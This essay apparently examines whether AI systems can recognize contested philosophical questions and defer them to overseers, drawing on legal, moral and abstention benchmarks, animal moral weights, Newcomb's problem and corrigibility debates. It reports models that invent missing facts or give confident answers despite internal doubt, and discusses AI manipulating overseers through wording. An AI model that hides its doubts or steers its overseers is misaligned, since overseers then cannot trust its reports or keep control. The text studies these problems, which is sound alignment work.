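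A second model grades the explanation. A response earns five points out of ten for a correct prediction, up to two for mentioning the issues the court discussed, and up to three for reaching the court's conclusion on them. If the court discussed four issues below the main claim, a response that predicts the order correctly, mentions three of the issues and gets two of them right would earn 5 + 1.5 + 1.5, or 8 points. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 12 models that Lee and colleagues compared, with an average of 5.71.

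In the insurance case, o3 considered what had caused the death but reached the wrong conclusion because a paramedic's report misled it. EXAONE-3.5 never broke the main issue into smaller ones. In this report's terms, o3's mistake would be an answering error and EXAONE's a recognizing error.

Lee and colleagues then found that giving a model relevant legal material to consult improved both its coverage of issues and its conclusions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that score well, improved its conclusions but reduced the number of issues it covered. Training can therefore push the two abilities in opposite directions, which is the danger Dai saw in developers investing in the abilities that customers pay for.

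The benchmark's scoring weights may explain part of the result. If training used the same weights, a model earned few points for covering an issue without resolving it, so it lost little by dropping the issues it found hard. Developers who care about recognition could give it more weight, but they would have to watch for padding, because a model can earn points for coverage by mentioning everything.

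We can't tell from the scoring which ability takes less competence, though. A response gets credit for resolving an issue only if it also mentions the issue, so no model can be credited with resolving more issues than it covers. Lee and colleagues gave coverage fewer points because they assumed it is easier, which is roughly the claimed asymmetry.

### Identifying moral considerations and integrating them

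*MoReBench* (2025) applies similar grading to moral dilemmas. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. In one, a research agent could get scarce medicine for sick children by bending the reporting rules. Some criteria concern *identifying* the relevant considerations and assumptions. Others concern *logical process*, which is how well the reasoning explains how the considerations interact and makes trade-offs between them.

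A second language model applied the criteria to the reasoning that 14 models produced before their final answers. On average, the models met 52.7 percent of the identifying criteria and 47.9 percent of the logical ones. Every model scored higher on the identifying criteria, with gaps ranging from 1.4 points for the small model GPT-oss-20b (55.9 and 54.5 percent) to 9.5 points for Claude Opus 4.1 (52.8 and 43.3 percent).

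This fits the asymmetry, but the margin is small, and the models' scores for identifying considerations and for integrating them correlate at about 0.985 across the 14 models. Taken at face value, this means a developer would be unlikely to find a model that was good at spotting what mattered but bad at moral reasoning.

This correlation may be misleading, however, because longer reasoning has more chances to meet any criterion. Small models sometimes beat larger ones from the same family, apparently because they wrote out more steps. Models that write more would then score higher on both measures, whatever their abilities. Also, the correlation among the dental students compares people, while this one compares whole models that differ greatly in how they were built and how much they write.

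The scenarios are also easy to recognize as moral questions. They ask what someone should do when something is obviously at stake, so the model only has to find the relevant considerations. In one case about using AI for mental health care, Gemini-2.5-Flash overlooked the patients. That is a serious omission, but it is a different failure from handling a scheduling task without noticing that it raises a moral question.

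For MoReBench, experts wrote high-quality reasoning for both opposing choices in 30 cases, and the two sets got nearly equal scores, 0.53 and 0.55. So it seems possible to grade reasoning about a dilemma without first agreeing on the verdict.

### Questions that a model should not answer

The learning theory discussed earlier describes how a machine could decline to answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested whether language models do. They combined 20 sets of questions and gave them to 20 models released in 2024 and early 2025. More than 35,000 of the questions had no proper answer because they rested on a false premise, asked for something nobody knows, depended on personal opinion, or omitted a necessary fact. For example, if a dog is prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, no one can work out the dose without knowing the dog's weight.

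A model passed if it declined to answer, expressed doubt, or pointed out what was missing. Results ranged from nearly perfect on a set called Known Unknowns to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Models generally did well on questions whose answers nobody knows and poorly on most others. Bigger models in the Llama family did hardly better than small ones.

Known unknowns resemble listed questions, and the question about the dog resembles a spreadsheet without a cell for *w*. When an answer is famously unknown, a model can answer correctly by repeating what many people wrote in its training text, but when a number is missing, it has to work out what the answer depends on and notice that this information is absent. The models' pattern of success is therefore roughly what we would expect if it is easy to recognize a question from testimony and hard to show the assumption behind an answer.

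Kirichenko and colleagues expected that models trained to reason step by step might do better. They compared two such models with the ordinary models they were built from, and the reasoning models declined to answer 24 percent less often on average. They solved more of the ordinary problems but were worse at declining, even in mathematics, the main focus of their training. One of them, s1, often invented the missing facts. When the researchers let it think for longer, its accuracy rose, but its ability to decline stayed the same or got worse.

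In their written reasoning, the models often wondered whether a problem could be solved, then gave a definite answer without mentioning the doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. If that is right, the failure is partly one of disposition rather than capability, a distinction Carlsmith drew for philosophy. The purchasing agent's doubts don't help its owner if the agent senses that something is wrong but doesn't flag it.

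Both findings come from models that developers have since replaced, so they are evidence about a training method, not about today's best systems. Training that rewards a model only when its answer matches the correct one never rewards it for declining to answer. The resulting habit of answering could plausibly carry over to questions without a correct answer, though developers can change what the training rewards.

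### Asking outright and waiting to see

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried giving the models a general instruction that described the kinds of situation in which to hold back. The models then declined more often when they should, without a significant increase in declining when they shouldn't. The researchers doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. But a standing instruction that works would be very useful for the plan to hand questions over, whether or not the model understands why it works.

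This is the closest available evidence on how much worse a system is at recognizing questions when nobody asks it to look for them, which matters more than any single score. LegalBench names the area of law in its questions, LexIssue requires a list of the issues in a case that is plainly a dispute, and MoReBench presents a dilemma. A grant-maker's program gets a spreadsheet and a request to rank the rows, with no instruction to look for philosophical questions.

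Nobody seems to have published a test of how often language models mention that an ordinary task depends on decision theory, moral weight or personal identity when the prompt doesn't say so. The critiques that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues collected cover decision theory and ethics, but they test whether a model can judge an argument it is given.

The experiment would not be hard to run. It needs pairs of tasks that look alike, one of which depends on a contested question while the other doesn't. The three cases used throughout this report supply examples:

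| Task | Depends on a contested question | Looks similar but doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Buy parts from a supplier that offers a rebate | Its past forecasts of the agent were right 90% of the time, and it has already packed the lot | Its forecasts were right 50.2% of the time |
| Rank two projects that cost $10,000 | 20,000 hen-years out of a cage, or 100 healthy human years | 90 hen-years out of a cage, or 100 healthy human years |
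| Decide whether an advance directive applies | The patient has dementia, has forgotten the directive and seems to want to live | The patient remembers the directive, is competent and repeats her refusal |

Each model would do the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it gets only the task. In the second, it also gets a standing instruction to report any important choice that the facts and its instructions don't settle. In the third, the researchers ask it directly whether the decision depends on a disputed philosophical question. They would mix the test cases with many ordinary ones so that the model has no reason to suspect it is being tested on philosophy.

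Suppose that, over 200 pairs, a model flags 95 percent of the contested cases when asked outright, 80 percent under the standing instruction and 15 percent when given only the task, and that it rarely flags the similar but harmless cases. It would then be able to recognize these questions but seldom do so unasked, and the instruction would close most of the gap. If it flagged only 30 percent even when asked outright, the main problem would be its ability to recognize them. If it flagged the contested hens case and the harmless one equally often, it would be reacting to the word "hen."

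To test the asymmetry, the researchers would also need to measure answering. They could ask many models, from weak to strong, to defend a choice in the same cases, and have philosophers grade the reasoning without regard to the verdict, as MoReBench did. If the asymmetry is real, some fairly weak models should flag nearly all the contested cases, with few false alarms, while still reasoning poorly about them. If only models that reasoned well could recognize the cases reliably, the plan would lose most of its appeal. The researchers should hold response length fixed, since otherwise models that write more will score better on both measures.

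### Who decides what there was to notice

All these tests are limited by the need to decide in advance what a good respondent should notice, and the new one would be too. Experts chose the issues in the dental conversations, guided by the profession's code of ethics. Judges and lawyers determined the issues in the Korean and Chinese cases, and philosophers wrote MoReBench's criteria. A respondent who noticed a real issue that the experts had overlooked would usually get no credit for it. For example, an agricultural college testing farm managers in 1955 might have given points for noticing that workers were underpaid, but none for asking whether hens should be in cages.

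The studies measure how well people and models find issues that others have already identified, most of them familiar, such as consent, fault and fairness. The results are reasonable evidence about known issues but almost no evidence about the unidentified ones that worried Dai.

Researchers could reduce the problem by having philosophers read every flag that matches nothing on their list and add the sound ones. This would catch questions that some model raised and the experts missed, but not those that no model or expert noticed.

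A more radical test would use a question that is listed now but wasn't always. Researchers could train a model only on text that predates the literature on Newcomb's problem, then give it the supplier's offer. If it pointed out the conflict, it must have recognized the question by insight. Failure would prove less, because a model trained on so much less text would probably be weak in general. The researchers would have to check that it could at least do the arithmetic.

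## When recognizing a question requires part of its answer

Researchers who test a model on matched pairs can label the hens decision as contested only because they already think hens might matter. Similarly, an AI system that chooses what to flag has to decide which of its assumptions are important, and that decision can depend on a view about the question it ought to hand over.

A system also needs part of the answer to notice a question that its own assumptions hide, and to put that question to its overseer. Recognizing a question remains easier than answering it only if that part is small.

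### Ranking questions by importance

Almost every decision involves a philosophical assumption. An agent that orders a box of screws assumes that a supplier's past deliveries help predict its future ones, though philosophers since David Hume have struggled to justify inferring the future from the past. It also assumes that it need not consider the wages of the people who made the screws. If it flagged every such assumption, its owner would have no time for the flags that matter, like the overseer whose 2,079 flags left her time for only ten sound ones.

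So a useful recognizer has to rank questions. Carlsmith gives some reason to think this will often be easy. He says people get philosophical questions wrong all the time, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person, and life goes on. Some of these mistakes are harmful, but he thinks they are catastrophic only if they send people permanently down the wrong path. He adds that unclear cases often matter less because they are unclear. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but whatever makes her unsure also makes the pattern less like the living things she cares about.

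That helps with one odd pattern, but not much with hens. Perhaps each hen counts for less than a person, but farmers keep billions of them.

Suppose an egg company's planning system is about to change the housing of 200,000 hens. It must ask the managers about any plan that matters at least as much as a similar effect on 1,000 people. If each hen counts for 0.01 of a person, the plan matters as much as one affecting 2,000 people, and the system asks. If each hen counts for 0.001, the plan matters as much as one affecting 200 people, and the system goes ahead without asking. The system therefore asks only if each hen counts for at least 0.005 of a person, which is 1,000 divided by 200,000.

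The managers therefore hear about the disputed weight only if the system already gives hens a fairly high weight. If the true weight is 0.01 and the system uses 0.001, it doesn't ask, even though asking might have corrected the error. The system doesn't need the exact weight, but it does need to know whether the weight is above 0.005, and people who study the matter disagree about that.

### Estimates of what a hen counts for

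Rethink Priorities, a research organization, published estimates of the *welfare range* of 11 farmed species, meaning the difference between the best and worst states an animal can experience, as a fraction of the human range. Its researchers listed more than 90 traits that might indicate how intensely an animal feels, searched the scientific literature for evidence of each, and adjusted the results for the chance that the animal feels nothing. For chickens, the median estimate was 0.332, and the 95th percentile (0.869) was more than 400 times the 5th (0.002).

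Rethink Priorities warns against reading the median as "one person equals three chickens." A welfare range describes how intense feelings can be at a given time, so the value of a plan also depends on how far it moves the animals within their range. Suppose a caged hen is halfway to the worst state she can experience, and a hen in a cage-free barn is a quarter of the way there. If a hen's range is a tenth of a person's, a year out of the cage is worth 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025 healthy human years.

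The same sum gives the grant-maker a range of values for *w*. At the 5th percentile, *w* is 0.0005, and her 20,000 hen-years are worth 10 healthy human years. At the median they are worth 1,660, and at the 95th percentile 4,345. The clinic's 100 healthy human years lie between the 5th-percentile and median figures, so she cannot tell from these estimates which project ranks first, though the hens come out ahead over most of the interval.

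The egg company's plan is simpler if it moves hens as far within their range as a similar plan would move people within theirs. If equal suffering also counts equally, a hen's weight is then just her welfare range:

| Weight per hen | The plan matters as much as one that affects | Does the system ask? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 200 people | No |
| 0.002 (Rethink Priorities, 5th percentile) | 400 people | No |
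| 0.01 | 2,000 people | Yes |
| 0.332 (Rethink Priorities, median) | 66,400 people | Yes |
| 0.869 (Rethink Priorities, 95th percentile) | 173,800 people | Yes |

The size of the plan also matters. A plan that affects 500,000 hens or more passes the threshold at every weight from 0.002 to 0.869, and one that affects 1,150 hens or fewer passes it at none. A system could rank these plans correctly without any view about where the true weight lies in that interval. Its ranking depends on the disputed answer only for plans between these sizes, which probably include most of a single egg company's decisions.

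Critics doubt that the interval is in the right place. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects that scientists have hardly studied many of the traits in some species. The researchers also scored each trait as present or absent, so a shrimp and a bonobo both count as "social," though the bonobo's social life is far more complex. *Two critiques of Rethink Priorities' Moral Weights project* adds that the scoring counts the same evidence several times. A pig gets separate credit for behavior that resembles anxiety, fear, depression and panic, but a pig that shows fear almost certainly shows the others too. *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* points out that multiplying the share of traits an animal has by the probability that it is sentient gives a result close to the medians, so any doubt about the list of traits carries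 over to the estimates.

Bob Fischer, the philosopher who led the project, told Brobin that he agreed with all the limitations and had never taken the precise numbers very seriously. He noted that better studies of neglected animals such as fish would raise some estimates, while scoring traits by degree would lower others, and that nobody knows the net effect. He agreed that low confidence is right but said we should have low confidence in the alternatives too.

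According to the website for Fischer's book *Weighing Animal Welfare*, there is no accepted method for comparing welfare across species. Rethink Priorities assumes that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them, and calls the rival view "very hard to defend." Its interval therefore reflects uncertainty about what a hen can feel, but not about whether her feelings count as much as a person's. Counting them a tenth as much would lower the median to 0.033 and the 5th percentile to 0.0002.

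### Ranking by the highest credible weight

The system could rank plans by the highest credible weight instead of its own estimate. If that weight is 0.869, it would ask about every plan that affects at least 1,151 hens, whether its own estimate was 0.001 or 0.5.

But this brings back the false alarms. Suppose a catering group's buying agent makes 1,000 decisions a year, of which 600 affect 500 hens each, 300 affect 2,000, 80 affect 20,000 and 20 affect 600,000. If it ranks by the median weight of 0.332, it asks about 100 of them. If it ranks by 0.869, it asks about 400. At half an hour each, those 400 questions take someone 200 hours a year. If the true weight is 0.01, only 20 of them were worth asking.

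The method also gives the most weight to the animals scientists know least about, because their intervals are wider. Rethink Priorities puts the median welfare range of a shrimp at 0.031, less than a tenth of a chicken's, but its 95th percentile for shrimp is 1.149, which is higher than the figure for chickens and implies that a shrimp's feelings could be more intense than a person's. At the 95th percentile, an order of 871 shrimp passes the threshold, so a restaurant's system might have to consult the owner about an ordinary weekend's order.

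Somebody also has to decide which weights are credible. *Moral Weights of Animals, Considering Viewpoint Uncertainty* reports a simulation that sampled the major views of scholars in animal ethics. Its 90 percent interval ran from an animal having no value to having as much value as a human. By that interval, the highest credible weight for a hen is 1, not 0.869. At the low end, *Two critiques* uses a 0.01 percent chance that black soldier flies are sentient as an example of a starting assumption. A reply from the project's side called that figure probably overconfident, and Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting the probability of sentience below 1 percent for such invertebrates or below 30 percent for chickens. So people disagree about which weights are credible for many of the same reasons they disagree about the weights themselves.

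Designers face this choice even when they want to leave the matter to their users. Rethink Priorities' Donor Compass lets donors choose how much weight to give animals. When a user asked for more low-weight options, Marcus Davis, the organization's chief executive, agreed that these could be valuable, but said that the tool was a simplification and that people with detailed views should use its advanced mode. A donor who sees only the simple version may reasonably assume that its options are the credible ones.

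Still, ranking by the highest credible weight requires less of the answer than ranking by the true weight, because it needs only a rough upper limit. A limit that is somewhat too high takes more of the overseer's time but doesn't hide the question from her. The system can also save most of that time by asking her about the question once instead of about each decision. It could tell the catering group's owner that 400 of the year's purchases may depend on how much a hen counts, ask her what weight to use, and apply her reply to all of them.

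This replaces 400 flags with one, but it works only if the dispute comes down to a number or a rule that the overseer can set in advance, and only if the system knows that hens belong in the calculation.

### Assumptions that hide the question

The physicist William Newcomb devised his problem about 1960, and Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick reported that almost everyone found the right choice obvious, but that they split about evenly over which choice it was, with "large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly."

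Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between the principle of choosing the act with the highest expected value and the principle of choosing an act that does better than its rivals whatever the facts turn out to be. Both principles were standard well before 1960, and they lead to the same choice in nearly all ordinary decisions, so people could use both for a whole career without having to choose between them.

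A purchasing routine built on causal decision theory shows how an assumption can hide a question. The routine calculates that claiming the rebate is worth $1,000 more whether or not the lot is premium. Adding the fact that the supplier's forecasts are right nine times in ten doesn't change this result, because the routine uses it only to estimate the probability that the lot is premium, and that probability cancels out of the comparison. No further data about the supplier would cause the routine to flag its method as questionable.

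So the missing competence is also the one needed to notice the gap, much as Kruger and Dunning proposed for grammar. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* makes a similar point about language, that someone with a shallow understanding of it often doesn't notice when a sentence is ambiguous and so misreads instructions without realizing it. Suppose the firm's owner tells her agent to "get the best deal." That could mean getting the best deal available now that the supplier has packed the lot, or acting like the buyers who usually get the best deals. A causal routine will take it the first way and won't notice the second.

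Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld remarked in *The Evolution of Physics* (1938) that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it, because the solution may require only mathematical or experimental skill. If that were generally true in philosophy, recognizing a question that nobody had raised yet would be harder than answering it. Newcomb's problem fits this description only partly. Formulating it took unusual insight, since the principles of dominance and expected utility had coexisted for years before anyone made the conflict between them famous. But solving it has taken more than skill, since philosophers still haven't agreed on a solution. So recognizing a question that nobody has raised can be very hard without being harder than answering it.

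In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1985), the philosopher Barbara Herman gave a more general account of how people notice moral questions. She started from a problem for Immanuel Kant's ethics. Kant asks people to test the principle behind an act by considering whether everyone could act on it, but the test covers only what a person includes in describing the act. A clerk who describes his act as "buying eggs at the lowest price" will find nothing wrong with the principle, because his description doesn't mention the hens.

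Herman answered that people bring what she called "rules of moral salience" to the situations they face. They learn these rules as part of their upbringing. The rules pick out the features that call for moral attention, such as the fact that an act would injure somebody or involve a lie, but they are not themselves duties. Someone without them could apply Kant's test perfectly and still not know when to use it.

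These rules are not neutral, however. A child who learns that hurting an animal needs a justification has already learned that animals matter to some extent. On Herman's account, then, noticing that a decision raises a moral question requires part of a moral answer. For the hens, that part is roughly that *w* might be above zero, which a person can learn without knowing whether *w* is above 0.005. Anyone brought up to see hens as equipment would still miss the question.

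People who believe in the asymmetry can reply that developers can teach such rules once somebody has identified the question. Since 1969, developers have been able to teach a causal routine to ask its owner whenever another party has predicted its choice. The routine would then recognize the question by testimony and would only need to check for a prediction.

How well this works depends on how developers describe the trigger. Suppose two rival manufacturers use copies of the same purchasing program during a shortage of parts. If both programs order normally, each firm earns $50,000. If one hoards while the other orders normally, the hoarder's firm earns $70,000 and the other earns nothing. If both hoard, each firm earns $20,000. Hoarding earns the firm $20,000 more whatever the other program does, so a causal decision theorist hoards. But two copies with the same information will almost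 certainly do the same thing, so an evidential decision theorist expects $50,000 from ordering normally and $20,000 from hoarding.

Nobody in this example predicts anything, so a program that checks only for predictions won't ask its owner. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure, is a Newcomb problem. A program would catch both cases if it had learned that the two theories can disagree whenever its choice is evidence about something it doesn't cause. Teaching this general point takes more understanding than teaching a program to check for predictions, but it doesn't require knowing which theory is right.

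Developers could also run several programs with different assumptions and flag the decisions on which the programs disagree, much as the learner that must never be wrong compares its hypotheses. But if all the programs leave out the welfare of hens, this method won't flag egg purchases for that reason.

### When asking takes a side

Carlsmith observes that when a system notices an important question, its choice of whether and how to ask for help can itself involve that question. His main example is manipulation. He thinks people would, on reflection, care a great deal about whether AI systems manipulate them, but have only a rough idea of what manipulation is. Brainwashing clearly counts, while emotional rhetoric is harder to classify.

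Highly capable systems will be able to predict how people respond to their words much better than parents can predict how their children will respond. Such a system may know that its overseer will give one answer to one phrasing of a question and the opposite answer to another. If it asks her which phrasing would be manipulative, it has to choose how to phrase that question too. Carlsmith adds that a system may be unable to "just ask" because the case is too complicated for a person to understand or because there is no time.

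The problem can arise with much simpler systems. The grant-maker's program could ask her, "Should we pay for chicken housing while sick people go untreated?" Or it could ask, "Should we buy 20,000 hen-years outside a cage or 100 healthy human years?" She might well choose the clinic after the first question and the hens after the second. Someone who rejects a single scale would object that the second question, though it sounds more neutral, already puts hens and people on one. The program could show her both versions and explain the objection to each, which is probably the best it can do, but to write that explanation it must be able to state the rival positions fairly.

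### Whose values the question should respect

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that this difficulty is fundamental. He imagines a valet whose aging employer wants to see the family photo albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The employer won't have time to see them all, so the valet could influence the will just by putting flattering or unflattering photos of one grandnephew on top. A good valet would choose a representative selection.

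Armstrong then makes the case harder. The employer says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? Or suppose the employer is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but has a false picture of what he was like then. The valet has to choose whether to serve the man as he is, as he was, or as he imagines he was. The hospital faces a similar choice with the woman who signed the directive.

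In another version, the employer wants to give to a good charity but has only a vague idea of what makes one good. Nearly anything the valet teaches him will shape his values, and many different sets of values would fit the ideas he started with. Armstrong concludes that a strong form of corrigibility, in which the AI keeps its user in control even of powerful and long-term decisions, requires the AI to work out what people value. He thinks corrigibility adds little once the AI has done that. A list of forbidden methods is not a substitute for working out what people value, because an AI that could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant one-hour conversation would not need to lie or threaten.

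Armstrong thinks moderate forms of corrigibility are useful as "training wheels" while people build something better. In reply, Christiano proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the user's true values. He would ask the AI what it was trying to achieve in a conversation. If it said it wanted him to believe something, he would tell it not to influence his beliefs in ways he doesn't endorse, and a corrigible AI would change its behavior. An AI that was manipulating him would have to lie, and then keep lying to stay consistent, which is a more blatant failure and perhaps easier to detect.

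Armstrong answered that it is trivial to mislead a person with truthful answers. The valet could truthfully say that he was helping his employer write the will to the best of his abilities. Another participant raised a case with no bad intent. An AI might honestly offer to present the main arguments for and against some value, but overrate certain kinds of argument and present them very clearly. The user could question it at length, get honest replies, and still end up with a mistaken view.

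Christiano accepted that this could happen. He said he was hoping only for an AI that tries to help people in the way they want to be helped, so that they are no worse off than if they had reflected without it, not for one that removes the possibility of moral error. By that standard, the valet can ask his employer how he would like to learn about charities. The valet doesn't have to know which charity is best, but he does have to notice that how he teaches will affect the choice.

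This reply seems to meet Armstrong's objection for ordinary decisions, where the user can say how he wants to proceed. It works less well where he has no view about that either, because the system will then follow its own habits.

### Questions that change the person who answers

Dai objected that queries might corrupt the overseer's values, partly because a corrigible AI in a fast-moving world might have to ask about many things. He couldn't see what it should do if the questions themselves did damage. Wanting to be cautious wouldn't be enough, because people might not know how.

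Shah replied that the problem doesn't depend on AI. If a question would corrupt someone's values when an AI asks it, it would presumably also corrupt them if the person thought of it alone. People who wanted a theory of how values become corrupted could develop one with the AI's help, and the AI could hold back risky questions until the theory was ready. Shah also expected overseers who care about philosophy to think about the danger, since many people already do. If those overseers made their concern clear, a corrigible AI would try not to corrupt them. He thought deliberate corruption, such as a company's attempt to change its customers' values, was mainly a problem of incentives, and he was much less sure about it.

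The first of these replies is right that the danger isn't new, since advisers have always influenced the people they advise. But the danger may be much larger with an AI, which could put far more questions to one person than she would ever think of. Christiano, discussing Armstrong's post, was less troubled. He thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries had altered people's values, in ways they didn't endorse, more than AI will.

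The proposal to hold back risky questions is incomplete, because the AI has to tell which questions are risky before the theory exists, and for that it needs some idea of what separates corrupting a person's values from improving them. A rough idea might be enough, as a rough upper limit is for the hens. The AI could hold back any question whose answer it can easily change by rewording, which it could check without a theory. But it would then hold back many of the philosophical questions that most need an answer, including some that can't wait, like the one about the patient with pneumonia.

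Dai saw more promise in two of his other routes. An AI that understood philosophical reasoning could tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, and an AI that consulted idealized versions of its users could undo any corruption afterward. He warned that corruption from before the AI began consulting these idealized versions probably wouldn't be undone.

Leaving philosophical questions to later, wiser AI systems raises a related difficulty, because the first systems will influence what their successors count as wise. Suppose a foundation asks a system to organize research on how much hens matter, and the system treats this as a question only about hens' brains and behavior. It will commission studies of pain, train later systems on the results, and perhaps never ask whether a person's suffering counts for more than a hen's equal suffering. The later systems may be far more capable and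 still inherit the assumption that the question is only about brains and behavior.

Shah answered a similar worry by saying that people can simply tell an AI they care about philosophical progress, which is much stronger evidence of what they want than their past neglect of it. That should help if the neglect misled the system about their priorities, but less if the system's understanding of the question is incomplete, because the foundation did tell it that hens were important.

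Carlsmith thinks people need to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path. He suggests first building AI systems that don't go rogue and that help with work where exact philosophical judgment isn't essential, then using them to improve the rest. He makes an exception for manipulation because people will be talking to these systems from the start, so the systems need a good enough grasp of manipulation before they can help anyone develop a better one.

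### Conditions for the asymmetry

These difficulties suggest that recognizing a philosophical question and handing it over takes much less competence than answering it when four conditions hold:

1. People have already named the question, and the system can look up the rival answers.
2. The question is important on every credible answer, or the overseer can settle it once for many decisions.
3. The system's description of the decision includes the disputed factor, or something outside the system supplies it.
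4. The system can ask the right person in time, without taking a side through its wording, its choice of person or the delay.

If the first or third condition fails, the system needs insight into the question. If the second fails, it needs a rough answer. If the fourth fails, it may recognize the question perfectly and still have to answer part of it to defer.

The purchasing agent satisfies the first condition, but whether it satisfies the second depends on which decision theory it uses to measure the stakes. If causal decision theory is right, the wrong choice costs the firm $1,000. If evidential theory is right, it costs $79,000, the difference between $90,000 and $11,000. An agent that uses causal theory will therefore not report the choice to an owner who wants to hear only about choices worth more than $5,000. This is easy to fix, because both theories measure the stakes in dollars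 and the agent can use the larger figure. Few suppliers predict their customers' choices, so there will be few false alarms. A catalog of disputes can supply the factor that the agent's own calculation leaves out, and the agent can show its owner both calculations. In this case, recognizing the question is therefore easier than answering it, now that the question is listed.

In the grant-maker's case, philosophers have discussed how much hens matter, so the rival answers are available. Whether the second condition holds depends on the decision. The clinic would provide 100 healthy human years. If the hen project is worth 10, funding it instead loses 90. If it is worth 1,660, funding the clinic loses 1,560. The choice is important either way, because the clinic's patients gain or lose however much hens matter. The egg company isn't choosing between hens and patients, so its planning system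 can conclude that almost nothing is at stake if it gives hens a low weight. To avoid this, it has to use a weight at the high end of the credible range or ask its managers once which weight to apply. Neither system will do any of this if its spreadsheet has no row for hens. The grant-maker's program also has to word its question carefully.

The advance directive case clearly meets the first two conditions. Dworkin and Dresser set out the rival answers, and both would regard a wrong decision about the patient's life as grave. A records system that checks only whether the directive is valid has no field for what she wants now, but a nurse can report it. The fourth condition fails because the choice of whom to ask depends on who has authority over her treatment, and any delay favors one side. The hospital could adopt a rule to treat her while the committee meets, but it would have to do so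 before the system could safely defer. That rule would also give priority to her present interests for as long as the discussion lasts.
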